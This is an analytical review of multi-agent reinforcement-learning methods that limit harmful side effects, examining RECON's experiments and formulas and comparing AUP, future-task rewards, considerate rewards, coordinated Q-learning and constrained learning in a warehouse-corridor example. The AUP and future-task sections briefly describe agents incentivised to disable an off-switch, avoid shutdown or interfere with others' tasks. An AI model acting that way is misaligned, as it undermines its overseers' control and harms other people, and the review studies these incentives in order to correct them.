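The test with real robots used two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots common in research. They made deliveries on an indoor map, and the team received a penalty whenever one or both robots were on a marked spot. The layout made some harm unavoidable. The paper presents the test as a version of the underwater task, while Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page describes robots carrying boxes of different sizes around a warehouse.

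| Method | Harmful states encountered | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive policies | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| Generalised RECON, with counterfactual data | 10.33% | 5.33 |

RECON cut encounters by 30 percentage points, or about three quarters. That is more than five times the standard deviation of any method except the difference reward, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't say how many runs they made. They also don't define the percentage exactly. If it is the share of a robot's steps that were harmful, a longer route would lower it even if the robot crossed just as many marked spots.

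The other two results are stranger. The difference reward barely improved on robots that ignored side effects. Yet a single robot with a box on a marked spot incurs the penalty, and without the box there would be no penalty. A difference reward that works as intended should therefore assign that robot the full penalty, giving it a clear incentive to go around the spot if its task allows.

The considerate reward did worse than the naive policies, which take no precautions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that with so few robots, each faces a smaller joint penalty and is less careful. This could explain why the considerate reward did only about as well as the naive policies, but not why it did worse, because naive robots aren't careful at all. The 6.5-point gap may be due to chance or to a problem with the design of the comparison.

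### Were the comparisons fair?

RECON measures blame by asking how far a robot could have lowered the joint penalty, so it subtracts the smallest penalty among the robot's alternatives. In the latest preprint of the paper, the formula for the difference reward subtracts the largest one:

$$B_i(s) = R_N(s) - \max\,\{\, R_N(s') : s' \in s_c^{i,v} \,\}$$

In the earlier example, robots A and B carry big shelves through a corridor and C carries a small one, for a joint penalty of 12.37. The penalty would have been 8.32 if A had carried nothing and 9.13 if A had carried a small shelf. It would have been 10.99 if C had carried nothing and 13.86 if C had carried a big shelf.

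| Robot | Subtracting the smallest alternative | Subtracting the largest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A (big shelf) | 4.05 | 3.24 |
| B (big shelf) | 4.05 | 3.24 |
| C (small shelf) | 1.39 | −1.49 |

The negative penalty is a problem because a robot that minimises its penalty would choose −1.49 over 0, so C would prefer the crowded corridor to an empty aisle. In effect, C would be rewarded for not carrying something bigger.

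The same thing could have happened on the real floor. With the example's values, a robot crossing a marked spot alone with a small box causes a penalty of 1.39. It would have caused 6.93 with a big box, so the formula assigns it blame of −5.55, which draws it towards the marked spots. A robot with a big box would still avoid them. If one robot carried each size, the two effects could roughly cancel, giving a result much like 38.86% against 40.33%. This is a guess, and it depends on test details that Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't report.

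There is also an innocent explanation for the formula. If one writes penalties as negative numbers, the largest alternative is the mildest one, and subtracting it gives −4.05, −4.05 and −1.39, which are the right amounts with a minus sign in front. The formula for the considerate reward also makes more sense this way:

$$R^i = w_1 \frac{R_1^i}{R_1^*} + w_2 \frac{R_N(s) - B_i(s)}{R_N^*}$$

Here $R_1^i$ is the robot's reward for its own task, $R_1^*$ and $R_N^*$ are the largest possible task reward and joint penalty, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The second term is the part of the joint penalty that falls on the other robots. If penalties are positive numbers, as they are in RECON's formulas, the combined reward rises when the others are penalised more, so a robot that maximises it will seek out harm. The robot avoids harm only if penalties are negative.

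So the two formulas may just follow a different sign convention from the rest of the paper. The difference reward would also be unaffected if each robot handled only one size of shelf, because the robot's only alternative would be to carry nothing, so the smallest and largest alternatives would be the same. The code that produced the results would show whether either explanation is right. Rustagi and Saisubramanian promised to publish it once the paper was accepted, but the project page has no link to it. Until someone can check the code, it would be wrong to say that they handicapped the difference reward, and unwise to put much weight on RECON's lead over it.

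Even with the right signs, the considerate reward is a loose adaptation. The original method plans for one agent and treats the others as part of its surroundings. In the adapted version, a robot's considerate reward includes only the part of the joint penalty assigned to other robots, which is small when there are few of them. If one of two robots carries a big box over a marked spot while the other is elsewhere, the joint penalty is 6.93. RECON's formula assigns 4.30 to the robot on the spot, so its considerate reward includes only the remaining 2.63. In a fleet of 25 with equal shares, it would include 96% of the penalty. The test with two robots is therefore close to the worst case for this method. The weights also matter a great deal, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't state which ones they used.

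Generalisation gave RECON a further advantage in the real-robot test. The only version of RECON with published figures there learns to predict penalties in new places, which neither of the other methods did. A robot using the plain difference reward has information only about the harm on its original route, so it could avoid one marked spot and run over another. Generalisation doesn't depend on RECON's blame formula, and one could train the same kind of model on difference rewards. In the simulations, plain RECON also beat the alternatives, which suggests that generalisation doesn't explain all of RECON's advantage.

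### Missing comparisons

The most useful comparison would have been an equal split, in which every robot receives the same share of the joint penalty. RECON's shares are often close to equal. In the example they are 4.34, 4.34 and 3.69, and an equal split would give each robot 4.12. Robots would therefore often choose the same routes under either method. Blame would still determine which robots replan when only half do, and choosing that half at random would test how much this matters.

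Without these two controls, the experiments can't separate the benefit of assigning blame well from the benefit of simply telling the robots about the harm. They measure how much harm is left, and a method could do well on that measure while blaming the wrong robots. Mu and Najib prove that under their Shapley-based rule, an agent's share never falls when its influence on the outcome grows. Rustagi and Saisubramanian offer no comparable result for RECON, but their simulations could conveniently be used to compare its shares with exact Shapley values, which are easy to compute for the penalty they use. For penalties whose exact Shapley values are harder to compute, they could have used Natan and colleagues' approximation with a small team.

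The experiments also leave out coordinated learning. Choudhury and colleagues, including Saisubramanian, had already proposed a way for robots to learn jointly to avoid side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian omit it because its optimisation becomes intractable for large problems. That is a fair reason to leave it out of tests with 100 robots, but not tests with two. A small test would have shown how much harm reduction, if any, is lost by using RECON, which is faster.

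### What did the robots give up?

A robot can avoid nearly all side effects by staying parked, so a lower penalty means little unless we also know how the change affected deliveries. Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't report the slack in their experiments or how well the robots did their tasks after replanning.

The omission of RECON's slack value is surprising, given the history of the method. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) made slack part of the problem definition. RECON plans with the same kind of ordering, so someone had to choose a slack value.

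The paper's remarks about completing the task "optimally" may mean that the slack was zero. If so, the experiments show how much harm the robots could avoid without doing any worse on their tasks. That result would depend on the maps. In the earlier corridor example, a robot loses 2.22 on its task by taking the detour, so with zero slack no robot would take it and RECON would change nothing. A map with many equally short routes would make RECON look very good.

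If the slack was more than zero, some of the improvement came from letting the robots work more slowly, and it's unclear whether the slowdown was reasonable. The comparison with the considerate reward would also be less informative, because its weighted sum can trade task performance against side effects at a different rate, so one method may have left less harm only because its robots sacrificed more task performance.

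*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on favours that harm an absent team, using language-model agents that do favours for one another. The penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours that were set up as traps. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount. Reporting both effects lets readers judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, which RECON's results do not allow.

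### A monitor that already knows the harm

In the simulations, the penalty comes from a formula. RECON's monitor has access to the model of side effects, and the same kind of penalty then measures how well the new plans work. The 2020 paper on slack studied several ways for a single agent to learn the penalty, such as from human feedback, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian didn't test RECON with a learned penalty.

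A learned penalty that exaggerated every harm by the same factor would leave the robots' plans unchanged, but one that missed some harms could lead the robots to cause them. For example, people may complain about corridors blocked during the day but not about a corridor that cleaners use at night, and robots that learn from those complaints might reroute their shelves through it. The published tests can't show how often this would happen, because their monitor never misses harms in this way.

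### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of October 2026, RECON appears to have no published replication, no follow-up experiment, and no later method that uses it as a baseline. One bibliographic record lists no citations of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's conference paper, but this is weak evidence because the record also omits all 32 of the paper's references.

Another group could rebuild the three settings from their descriptions, but it would have to choose its own slack, weights for the considerate reward and parameters for the penalty. A failure to reproduce RECON's lead would then be hard to interpret, because any of those choices could have caused it. The two-robot test would be easier to repeat, ideally with spots where harm occurs only when both robots cross them.

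## Do methods made for one agent work when the harm is joint?

Researchers had developed several ways to keep a single agent from causing side effects before anyone divided a joint penalty among robots. The main methods date from 2019 to 2022, and researchers tested them mostly in gridworlds, small simulated floors divided into cells. They are attractive for the warehouse because each robot could use one by itself, without a central program that has access to every robot's policy. Some can handle two robots blocking a corridor, but three robots are much harder, even for a method that measures the harm perfectly.

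### Keeping options open

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Having the agent preserve its ability to pursue many different goals can therefore protect the vase even if the designer forgot to do so explicitly.

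The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ in addition to the task reward $R$. For each one, the agent learns $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the most it could earn under that reward if it took action $a$ now. It then maximises

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Gains in ability count as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent about to be shut down could avoid shutdown without a penalty, because a running agent can achieve more than one that is off.

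The auxiliary rewards don't have to be related to the harm. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later version worked well with a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment. The original method failed one test when it had no model of its surroundings. The agent could disable its off-switch, but the shutdown was two steps away, so comparing one step of action with one step of inaction gave a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250.

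AUP has almost no effect in the corridor. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching a charger at the far end, ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that sets off at once can attain 0.599, and one that waits a step first can attain 0.569. Entering the corridor therefore changes the attainable reward by 0.030, whether the corridor contains two other shelves or none. Under transition independence, the other robots never affect where this one can go, so a penalty based on its own movements can't depend on them. Each step also adds a small penalty, so the fourteen-step aisle has a slightly higher total penalty than the corridor.

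A designer could add an auxiliary reward for keeping the corridor passable, but that would give up the main attraction of AUP, which is that designers don't have to anticipate the harm.

### Interfering with other agents

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a similar idea. They assume that an unknown second task will begin wherever the first one ends, and they reward the agent for remaining able to do it:

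$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state as an equally likely future goal, so the designer again doesn't have to list any harms.

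This reward can lead an agent to interfere with others. In one of the test gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a person, who eats it. Once the dish is gone, the agent can't complete any task that involves it, so the agent earns more reward by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. It exists if some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the default course of action when the task reward is set to zero.

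They also analyse a two-state example in which, by default, the environment moves irreversibly from the first state to the second. The agent gains by preventing the move if the first state is more than $1-\gamma$ times as likely as the second to be a future goal. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that means more than a twentieth as likely, so the incentive to prevent the move will be very common.

Warehouse robots constantly make legitimate changes that affect what other robots can do. If robot B takes a shelf to the counter, robot A would need longer to reach that shelf for a future task, so A could gain by getting in B's way.

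Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a *baseline policy*, which represents what would have happened by default, such as the agent doing nothing. If $s'$ is the state the baseline would have led to, a deterministic environment gives

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\,V_i^*(s')\big)$$

The agent now gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. In the sushi test, an agent that computed the values exactly took the dish in every episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

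The reward also reduced ordinary side effects. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no auxiliary reward caused two side effects per episode by pushing boxes into places it couldn't retrieve them from. The exact future-task agent caused none, and the neural-network version caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. The neural-network version caused 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for the agent with no auxiliary reward.

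Turner and colleagues use a different baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. In their example, a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal. If the comparison is instead with a world where the robot never acted, it can collect the reward and then throw the vase away to cancel its effect. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample to the step-by-step baseline, in which a robot opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the step-by-step comparison gives the robot no reason to close the door.

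Both baselines can fail with three robots. Suppose the designer has included tasks that require people to get through the corridor. With two big shelves, the corridor would have stayed passable if A had done nothing, so the future-task reward falls when A enters. With three, B and C would have blocked it anyway, so A's entry doesn't lower the reward. The baseline that stops A from snatching the sushi therefore also doesn't penalize A for blocking the corridor, and the same is true for B and C. Krakovna and colleagues explain that bad default outcomes don't count because the agent doesn't cause them. This is the but-for test again, and it misses the case where the other robots would have caused the harm anyway.

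With a different baseline, in which all three robots stay parked, A would receive a penalty for the blockage. But the penalty would not affect A's choice between the corridor and the aisle, because B and C block the corridor in both cases and A would lose the same amount either way.

The future-task reward also gives little weight to temporary harm. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each step before the final state counts a twentieth as much as the final state itself, when the shelves are no longer in the corridor.

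Even so, a method that needs no list of harms has an advantage over RECON, which needs a penalty function before it can assign blame. But an agent using such a method may avoid changes that people would welcome. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier penalty of the same kind, because it ignores human preferences.

### Including other people's rewards

AUP and the future-task method both measure what the agent itself could do. A tall robot can put a salt shaker on the top shelf without affecting its own future tasks, but a shorter person will have trouble reaching it. Alamdari and colleagues therefore give the agent a *considerate reward*, which includes the expected future rewards of others.

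They tested it in a simulated kitchen that a second agent uses after the first has finished. In one scenario, the first agent's cooking leaves traces of peanut, and the second agent is allergic to peanuts. With a version of the future-task method, the first agent took one extra step to clean the kitchen as if for itself, which left the second agent unable to cook. With the considerate reward, it took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen, and the second agent could cook as usual. In the salt scenario, the first agent took one extra step under both methods, but only the considerate agent put the shaker where the second could reach it without taking an extra step.

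The warehouse robots don't take turns, so the corridor needs a version for agents that act at the same time. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give one in the preprint of *Be Considerate*:

$$r_{sim}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

The agent's own reward is $r_1$. For each other agent $i$, the formula averages over the reward functions $r_j^{(i)}$ that $i$ might have, weighted by their probabilities $P(r_{ij})$. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha$ set how much each agent's reward counts.

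In the experiment, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key, use them to build a box in a factory, and then leave. There was only one key. The first agent learned with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and different values of $\alpha_2$, while the second followed a fixed policy.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
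| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave the lowest weights to the second agent's outcome, it left with the key. Returning the key made the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so the first agent returned it once the weight exceeded 1/90 (about 0.011). At weights above 1, the first agent also let the second go first, which made the first worse off by 8 and the second better off by 8. A weight just above 0.011 was therefore enough to produce nearly all the benefit.

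Larger weights can do harm. In a version where the agents took turns, a very considerate first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second, which lowered their average reward. In another example, a neighbour hates people crossing her garden. An agent that gives her a weight of 10 pays 50 to build a fence, and a third agent then has to go the long way round. Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that choosing coefficients to correct for this may be hard.

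The method assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies. Alamdari and colleagues made this assumption because a robot in a shared kitchen can't make people cooperate. The assumption also keeps the problem an ordinary MDP. In a 2024 follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, they present the approach as a way for an agent to respect people with different values.

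The considerate reward works well for two robots in the corridor if the designer includes the people waiting there among the "others". Suppose a blockage is a loss of 12 for them, and B is going through with a big shelf. If A also goes through, it gains 2.22 on its own task but the people lose 12. A will take the aisle if the reward gives the people's loss a weight of more than 2.22/12, or about 0.19. The considerate reward can also handle the three-second delays that add up over 200 crossings, because each crossing a robot avoids saves someone three seconds whatever the other robots do.

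*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) avoids weighing rewards against one another by using symbolic planning, in which a state is a list of true facts. It defines a *goal side effect* as making it impossible for another agent to reach a goal it could have reached before. In the paper's example, a truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and animals can't cross the oil. The shortest route cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of their possible goals. The truck can clean at most three cells, and with a better plan it blocks only one goal.

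They also define a *policy side effect*, in which another agent's plan for reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different plan would. For instance, with the truck's better plan, the raccoon can still reach a fountain, but not by the path it had planned.

In a test with a simulated storage depot, an ordinary plan blocked two of the other agents' goals, and a plan that preserved goals blocked none. Finding the goal-preserving plan took 16.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary one. Klassen and colleagues say that their approach doesn't cover agents that act at the same time. It also wouldn't count a moving blockage as a goal side effect, since people can still get through after the shelves have passed, though it would count one if the robots left their shelves in the corridor.

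### Learning the penalty from people

In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed the lexicographic approach, which puts the task first and side effects second, with some slack allowed on the task. Their agent starts without knowing about the side effects. It gathers feedback about its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met, and then replans. Their main result is that this reduces side effects, but different kinds of feedback introduce different biases.

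In the 2022 journal article, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a robot that dirties certain floors by pushing a box over them and a car that splashes water by driving through puddles at high speed. Correcting the agent as it worked required the least feedback. Asking people to approve or reject randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions, provided they rejected mildly harmful actions as well as severely harmful ones. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about states the demonstrator never visited.

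These methods depend on the agent's state including what causes the harm. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor from the box-pushing robot's state, it couldn't learn properly where pushing the box was harmful. A warehouse robot has the same problem with joint harm, because its state leaves out the other robots. People will approve of it carrying a big shelf through the corridor at a quiet time and object at a busy time, although its own state and action are the same. If the corridor is blocked on six trips out of ten and each blockage has a penalty of 12, the model will predict a penalty of about 7.2 for every trip. The robot will then avoid the corridor even when it is empty, as with RECON's learned penalties. Adding the number of nearby shelves to its state would help, if it has a sensor that can count them.

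The journal article also describes *environment shaping*, in which a person changes the surroundings, for example by removing the rug, and the agent replans. In the corridor, a recess where people can step aside would help however many robots come through, and the robots wouldn't need information about the harm. However, someone has to notice the problem first and be able to pay for the building work.

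### Why three robots stay in the corridor

Suppose three robots each carry a big shelf, and each counts a loss to the people in the corridor as much as a loss on its own task. A blockage is a loss of 12 for the people, and each detour is a loss of 2.22 for the robot that takes it.

| Robots in the corridor | Cost to people | Cost of detours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.22 | 14.22 |
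| 1 | 0 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

The total is lowest when two robots leave, but it rises when only one does. If A treats the other two robots' policies as fixed, leaving adds 2.22 to the total and helps nobody. The same is true for B and C, so all three stay. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though every robot's objective is to minimize the total.

Making A more considerate doesn't help either. With a weight of 100 on the people, A would count a loss of 1,200 whether it stayed or left, so it would still save 2.22 by staying. If A ignored its own task completely, it would be indifferent between the routes. Considerate rewards and impact penalties both fail here because the harm stays the same if only one robot changes route.

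The problem also occurs with penalties that have no threshold. Under the logarithmic penalty with $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first of three robots to leave reduces the penalty by 2.88, which is more than it loses by taking the detour. The first of four reduces it by 2.23, which is barely enough. The first of five reduces it by only 1.82, so all five stay and the penalty is 17.92, although they would lose only 11.1 in total if they all took the detour. Each extra robot adds less to the penalty when many are present, so considerate robots are least likely to leave when the corridor is most crowded.

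Uncertainty about the other robots can restore A's incentive to leave the corridor. Suppose B and C each use the corridor independently with probability $p$. A's choice matters only when exactly one of them is there, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.5, A's departure saves the people 6 on average, and a weight of 0.37 is enough to make it leave. If $p$ is 0.9, the saving is only 2.16 and A needs a weight of about 1.03. If $p$ is 1, no weight is enough. The considerate reward can represent this uncertainty because a fixed policy can be random, but the naive policies in the warehouse always take the same route.

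Robots avoid this problem if they arrive one after another and can see who is already there. The first enters the corridor. The second sees that it would complete the blockage, so it takes the aisle. The third finds one shelf in the corridor and also takes the aisle. This is the setting of Klassen and colleagues, where each agent plans from the state the previous one left. The Dec-MDP is different because no robot sees the whole joint state while it is working.

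Learning from feedback may work with three robots, depending on how people respond. If people object to every big shelf they see in the blocked corridor, all three robots learn a penalty for the corridor and none for the aisle. All three then leave, which lets people through, although only two needed to. Here, people have already assigned the blame by objecting to particular robots. If the feedback indicates only whether the corridor is blocked, A gets the same penalty on either route and stays.

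RECON works in a similar way. The blame it assigns makes A plan as though leaving would help, which is false if only A leaves. But B and C get the same blame and leave too, so people can get through. A robot using the considerate reward predicts more accurately what would happen if only it left, but it stays where it is.

Another solution is for the robots to choose their routes together, so that two of them can agree to leave. Choudhury and colleagues report that their collaborative method did better than non-collaborative methods in two settings.

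## Can agents avoid joint harm by coordinating, or by paying for it?

When two of three robots must leave a corridor before people can get through, robots that share a goal can agree on which two. Robots that work for different owners may have no reason to agree, but a charge for using the corridor could still get some of them to leave.

### Choosing a joint action

Choudhury and colleagues call their method *coordinated lexicographic Q-learning*, or C-LQL. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, and updates an entry each time it sees the action's result.

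Each robot first learns these values alone, for its own task. It then drops the actions outside its margin, as in RECON, and sends the remaining actions to the other members of its interaction groups.

One member of each group, the *delegate*, keeps a shared table $Q_l$ for side effects, with an entry for every combination of the members' states and actions. After each move, the delegate updates the entry for what the group just did:

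$$Q_l(s_l, a_l) \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,Q_l(s_l, a_l) + \kappa\,\big[r_l + \gamma\,Q_l(s'_l, a^*_l)\big]$$

Here $r_l$ is the group's penalty, written as a negative number, and $s'_l$ is the group's next state. The learning rate $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the entry. The term $a^*_l$ is the group's part of the best joint action in the next state.

A group can't find $a^*_l$ by itself, because a robot may belong to several groups and an action that is harmless in one may do harm in another. The robots therefore look for the joint action with the best total over all groups:

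$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_l Q_l(s_l, a_l)$$

This is a *distributed constraint optimisation problem* (DCOP), in which each agent sets its own variable and together they optimise a sum of functions that each involve only a few agents. The robots solve it with Max-Sum, an algorithm in which neighbours exchange messages about how good each action would be if the others responded optimally.

C-LQL's robots solve a new DCOP at every step, even after learning ends, and must observe one another's states to do so, whereas RECON's robots need no communication once they set out. But C-LQL needs no central program that has every robot's policy, and its robots never have to reveal their models of their own tasks.

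### One robot passes and the other waits

Suppose robots A and B, each carrying a big shelf, reach the corridor at the same time, and a penalty of 12 applies only if both enter in the same step. With a margin of 1, each robot may enter immediately or wait one step, but it may not take the aisle.

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | 12 | 0 |
| A waits | 0 | 0 |

If each robot instead learned alone from half the penalty, it would associate entering with a penalty of up to 6 and waiting with none. Both would then wait, possibly indefinitely. The shared table also has entries for one robot entering while the other waits, a combination that causes no side effects and lets both make their deliveries.

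The penalty alone doesn't select that outcome, because it is also zero when both wait. Choudhury and colleagues don't describe a tie-break, but an obvious one is to choose the joint action with the smallest total task loss. Suppose A loses 0.60 by waiting one step and B loses 0.70, because B's delivery is more urgent. If A enters, B's best response is to wait, so the total loss is 0.70. The total is only 0.60 if A waits and B enters. A therefore waits, B goes through, and A follows one step later.

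If each robot lost 0.60 by waiting, the two orders would be equally good. Entering and waiting would then be equally good for each robot, so both might enter. Giving each robot a tiny random preference would prevent this.

Coordination doesn't fix the problem with margins, though. If the penalty applied for as long as both robots were in the corridor, A would have to wait about ten steps and would lose 4.8 on its task. It would lose only 2.22 by detouring through the aisle, but the margin still allows ten short waits and forbids the detour.

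### The box-pushing and painting experiments

Choudhury and colleagues tested C-LQL on the noisy boxes and the congested painting corridors, with four to seven robots. They compared it with two methods in which robots learn separately. The first gives every member of a group an equal share of the group's penalty, which is the control missing from RECON's experiments. In the second, an oracle gives each robot its own penalty.

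With six robots pushing boxes, C-LQL removed about 60% of the side effects and the equal split about 50%, so most of the improvement came from telling the robots about the harm, and coordination added about ten percentage points. With coordination, the robots also gave up less task value for the improvement. The table shows the average share of task value they gave up in a test where they could use all their slack.

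| Robots | C-LQL | Equal split | Oracle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06% | 6.63% | 0.98% |
| 5 | 7.25% | 7.45% | 5.23% |
| 6 | 2.57% | 9.47% | 3.65% |
| 7 | 35.91% | 45.65% | 26.36% |

The equal split could also affect agents very unevenly. With four robots, one gave up 21.64% of its task value and another 0.54%. Under C-LQL, the losses ranged from 0.46% to 7.08%.

C-LQL did best with seven robots, removing 90% of the side effects. But those robots lost more than a third of their task value, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the method works "without using much slack". The seven-robot test used an area of 7 by 7 cells for each robot, whereas the tests with smaller teams used 5 by 5, so the greater loss may come from the larger area rather than the extra robot.

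The oracle penalty left more harm than the other two methods at every team size, even though it is tailored to each robot. Choudhury and colleagues don't specify how the oracle sets its penalties, and they acknowledge that such a model would be hard to obtain. The penalties may have been too mild, since the oracle's robots also usually gave up the least. This result matters for RECON because it shows that individual penalties can do worse than an equal split.

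In the painting test with five robots, C-LQL did better than the equal split only when the robots were allowed to lose more than 40% of their task value, though they actually lost less than 5%. Choudhury and colleagues attribute gaps like this between allowed and actual loss to the cautious rule that converts the total allowed loss into a limit for each step.

### Learning the joint penalty from people

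In these experiments, a simulator learns the robots' penalty function from a person's approval or rejection of joint actions. Approved actions get a penalty of zero, and rejected ones get a fixed positive penalty. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then predicts the penalty for joint actions the person hasn't judged.

Choudhury and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the questions. With *random queries*, the simulator picks joint states and actions at random. With *trajectories*, the person judges what the robots do as they follow their usual policies and occasionally take a random action. Five robots then learned from the resulting penalties.

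In the box-pushing test, random queries worked better as their number grew, and did about as well as perfect feedback. The results from trajectories fluctuated because the robots' usual routes gave the model little information about other joint actions. In the painting test, random queries were better at first, but with enough queries both methods removed about half the side effects.

Random queries may do worse in a warehouse. If 10 of the 400 cells are in a corridor, only one random query in 1,600 would show two particular robots there together. Queries taken from trajectories would show this far more often, because the robots use the corridor, but they would miss harm on routes that the robots switch to later. RECON also misses this harm when it assigns blame only for the original routes. A mixture of the two kinds of query would probably be best.

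People judge the joint action, so they don't have to decide which robot was at fault. But each delegate needs a penalty for its own group. If five robots in a row are pushing boxes and somebody objects to the noise, the simulator has to work out which of the four neighbouring pairs made it. Choudhury and colleagues don't explain how it does this, so the problem of dividing a penalty may recur among groups. They also assume that people always answer correctly.

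### Is coordination too slow for large teams?

Rustagi and Saisubramanian write that C-LQL doesn't scale because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. They cite a survey by Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, which only partly supports this claim. Finding the best solution to a distributed constraint optimisation problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, but the difficulty depends on how the agents are connected.

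According to Fioretto and colleagues, the work a robot does in each round of Max-Sum grows exponentially with its number of neighbours, not with the size of the team. If every robot has five actions, a robot with three neighbours has about 125 combinations to consider, and one with 99 has about $10^{69}$. Max-Sum finds the best joint action if the graph of connections has no loops, but it may never converge if there are loops.

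Choudhury and colleagues used only loop-free graphs in which no robot had more than three neighbours. Max-Sum should also handle a hundred robots pushing boxes in a row, because each would still have at most two neighbours. This is a prediction, since Choudhury and colleagues tested at most seven robots and reported no run times.

In the warehouse, any robot may meet any other in the corridor, so they all belong to one group. The shared table becomes too large before the DCOP is a problem. If each robot has 50 states and five actions, the table has 62,500 entries for two robots, 15.6 million for three, and 3.9 billion for four. The objection therefore holds for crowded corridors, where RECON can still plan for 100 robots, but it is too broad as a claim about large teams.

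Grouping only the robots near the corridor at a given moment would keep the tables smaller, but Choudhury and colleagues leave groups that change over time to future work.

### Putting a limit on shared harm

The methods so far put the task first. *Constrained* multi-agent learning reverses this, so that agents do as well as they can at their tasks while keeping the harm within a limit. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a typical formulation, with one cost $c$ for which all the agents share responsibility, and one budget $d$ for each episode. In a simple undiscounted form, the problem is

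$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

This order of priorities suits a corridor that leads to a fire exit better, if the limit is strict enough. However, the limit applies to an average, which can stay within the limit even when a few episodes are very bad.

The usual way to enforce such a limit is to put a price on the cost. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives each agent the reward

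$$r^i_\lambda(s^i, a^i) = r^i_0(s^i, a^i) - \lambda\, r^i_1(s^i, a^i)$$

where $r^i_0$ is the reward for its own task, $r^i_1$ is its own contribution to the shared cost, and $\lambda$ is the price. The price goes up when the total cost exceeds the limit and comes down when there is room to spare. For any given price, the agents can train separately. Because adjusting the price in the standard way can produce policies that break the limit, the agents learn policies that take the current price as an input. They can then respond as it changes, and they don't have to retrain if the designer chooses a different limit.

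Penalizing agents for joint harm works if the total harm is the sum of each agent's separate contribution, but a blocked corridor depends on several robots at once. Suppose the designer limits the average number of big shelves in the corridor to one. Three identical robots that face the same penalty will all enter when it is low and all leave when it is high. If all three are there a third of the time, they meet the limit exactly, but people can't get through during that time. The designer could limit blockages directly, but then the robots could no longer train separately.

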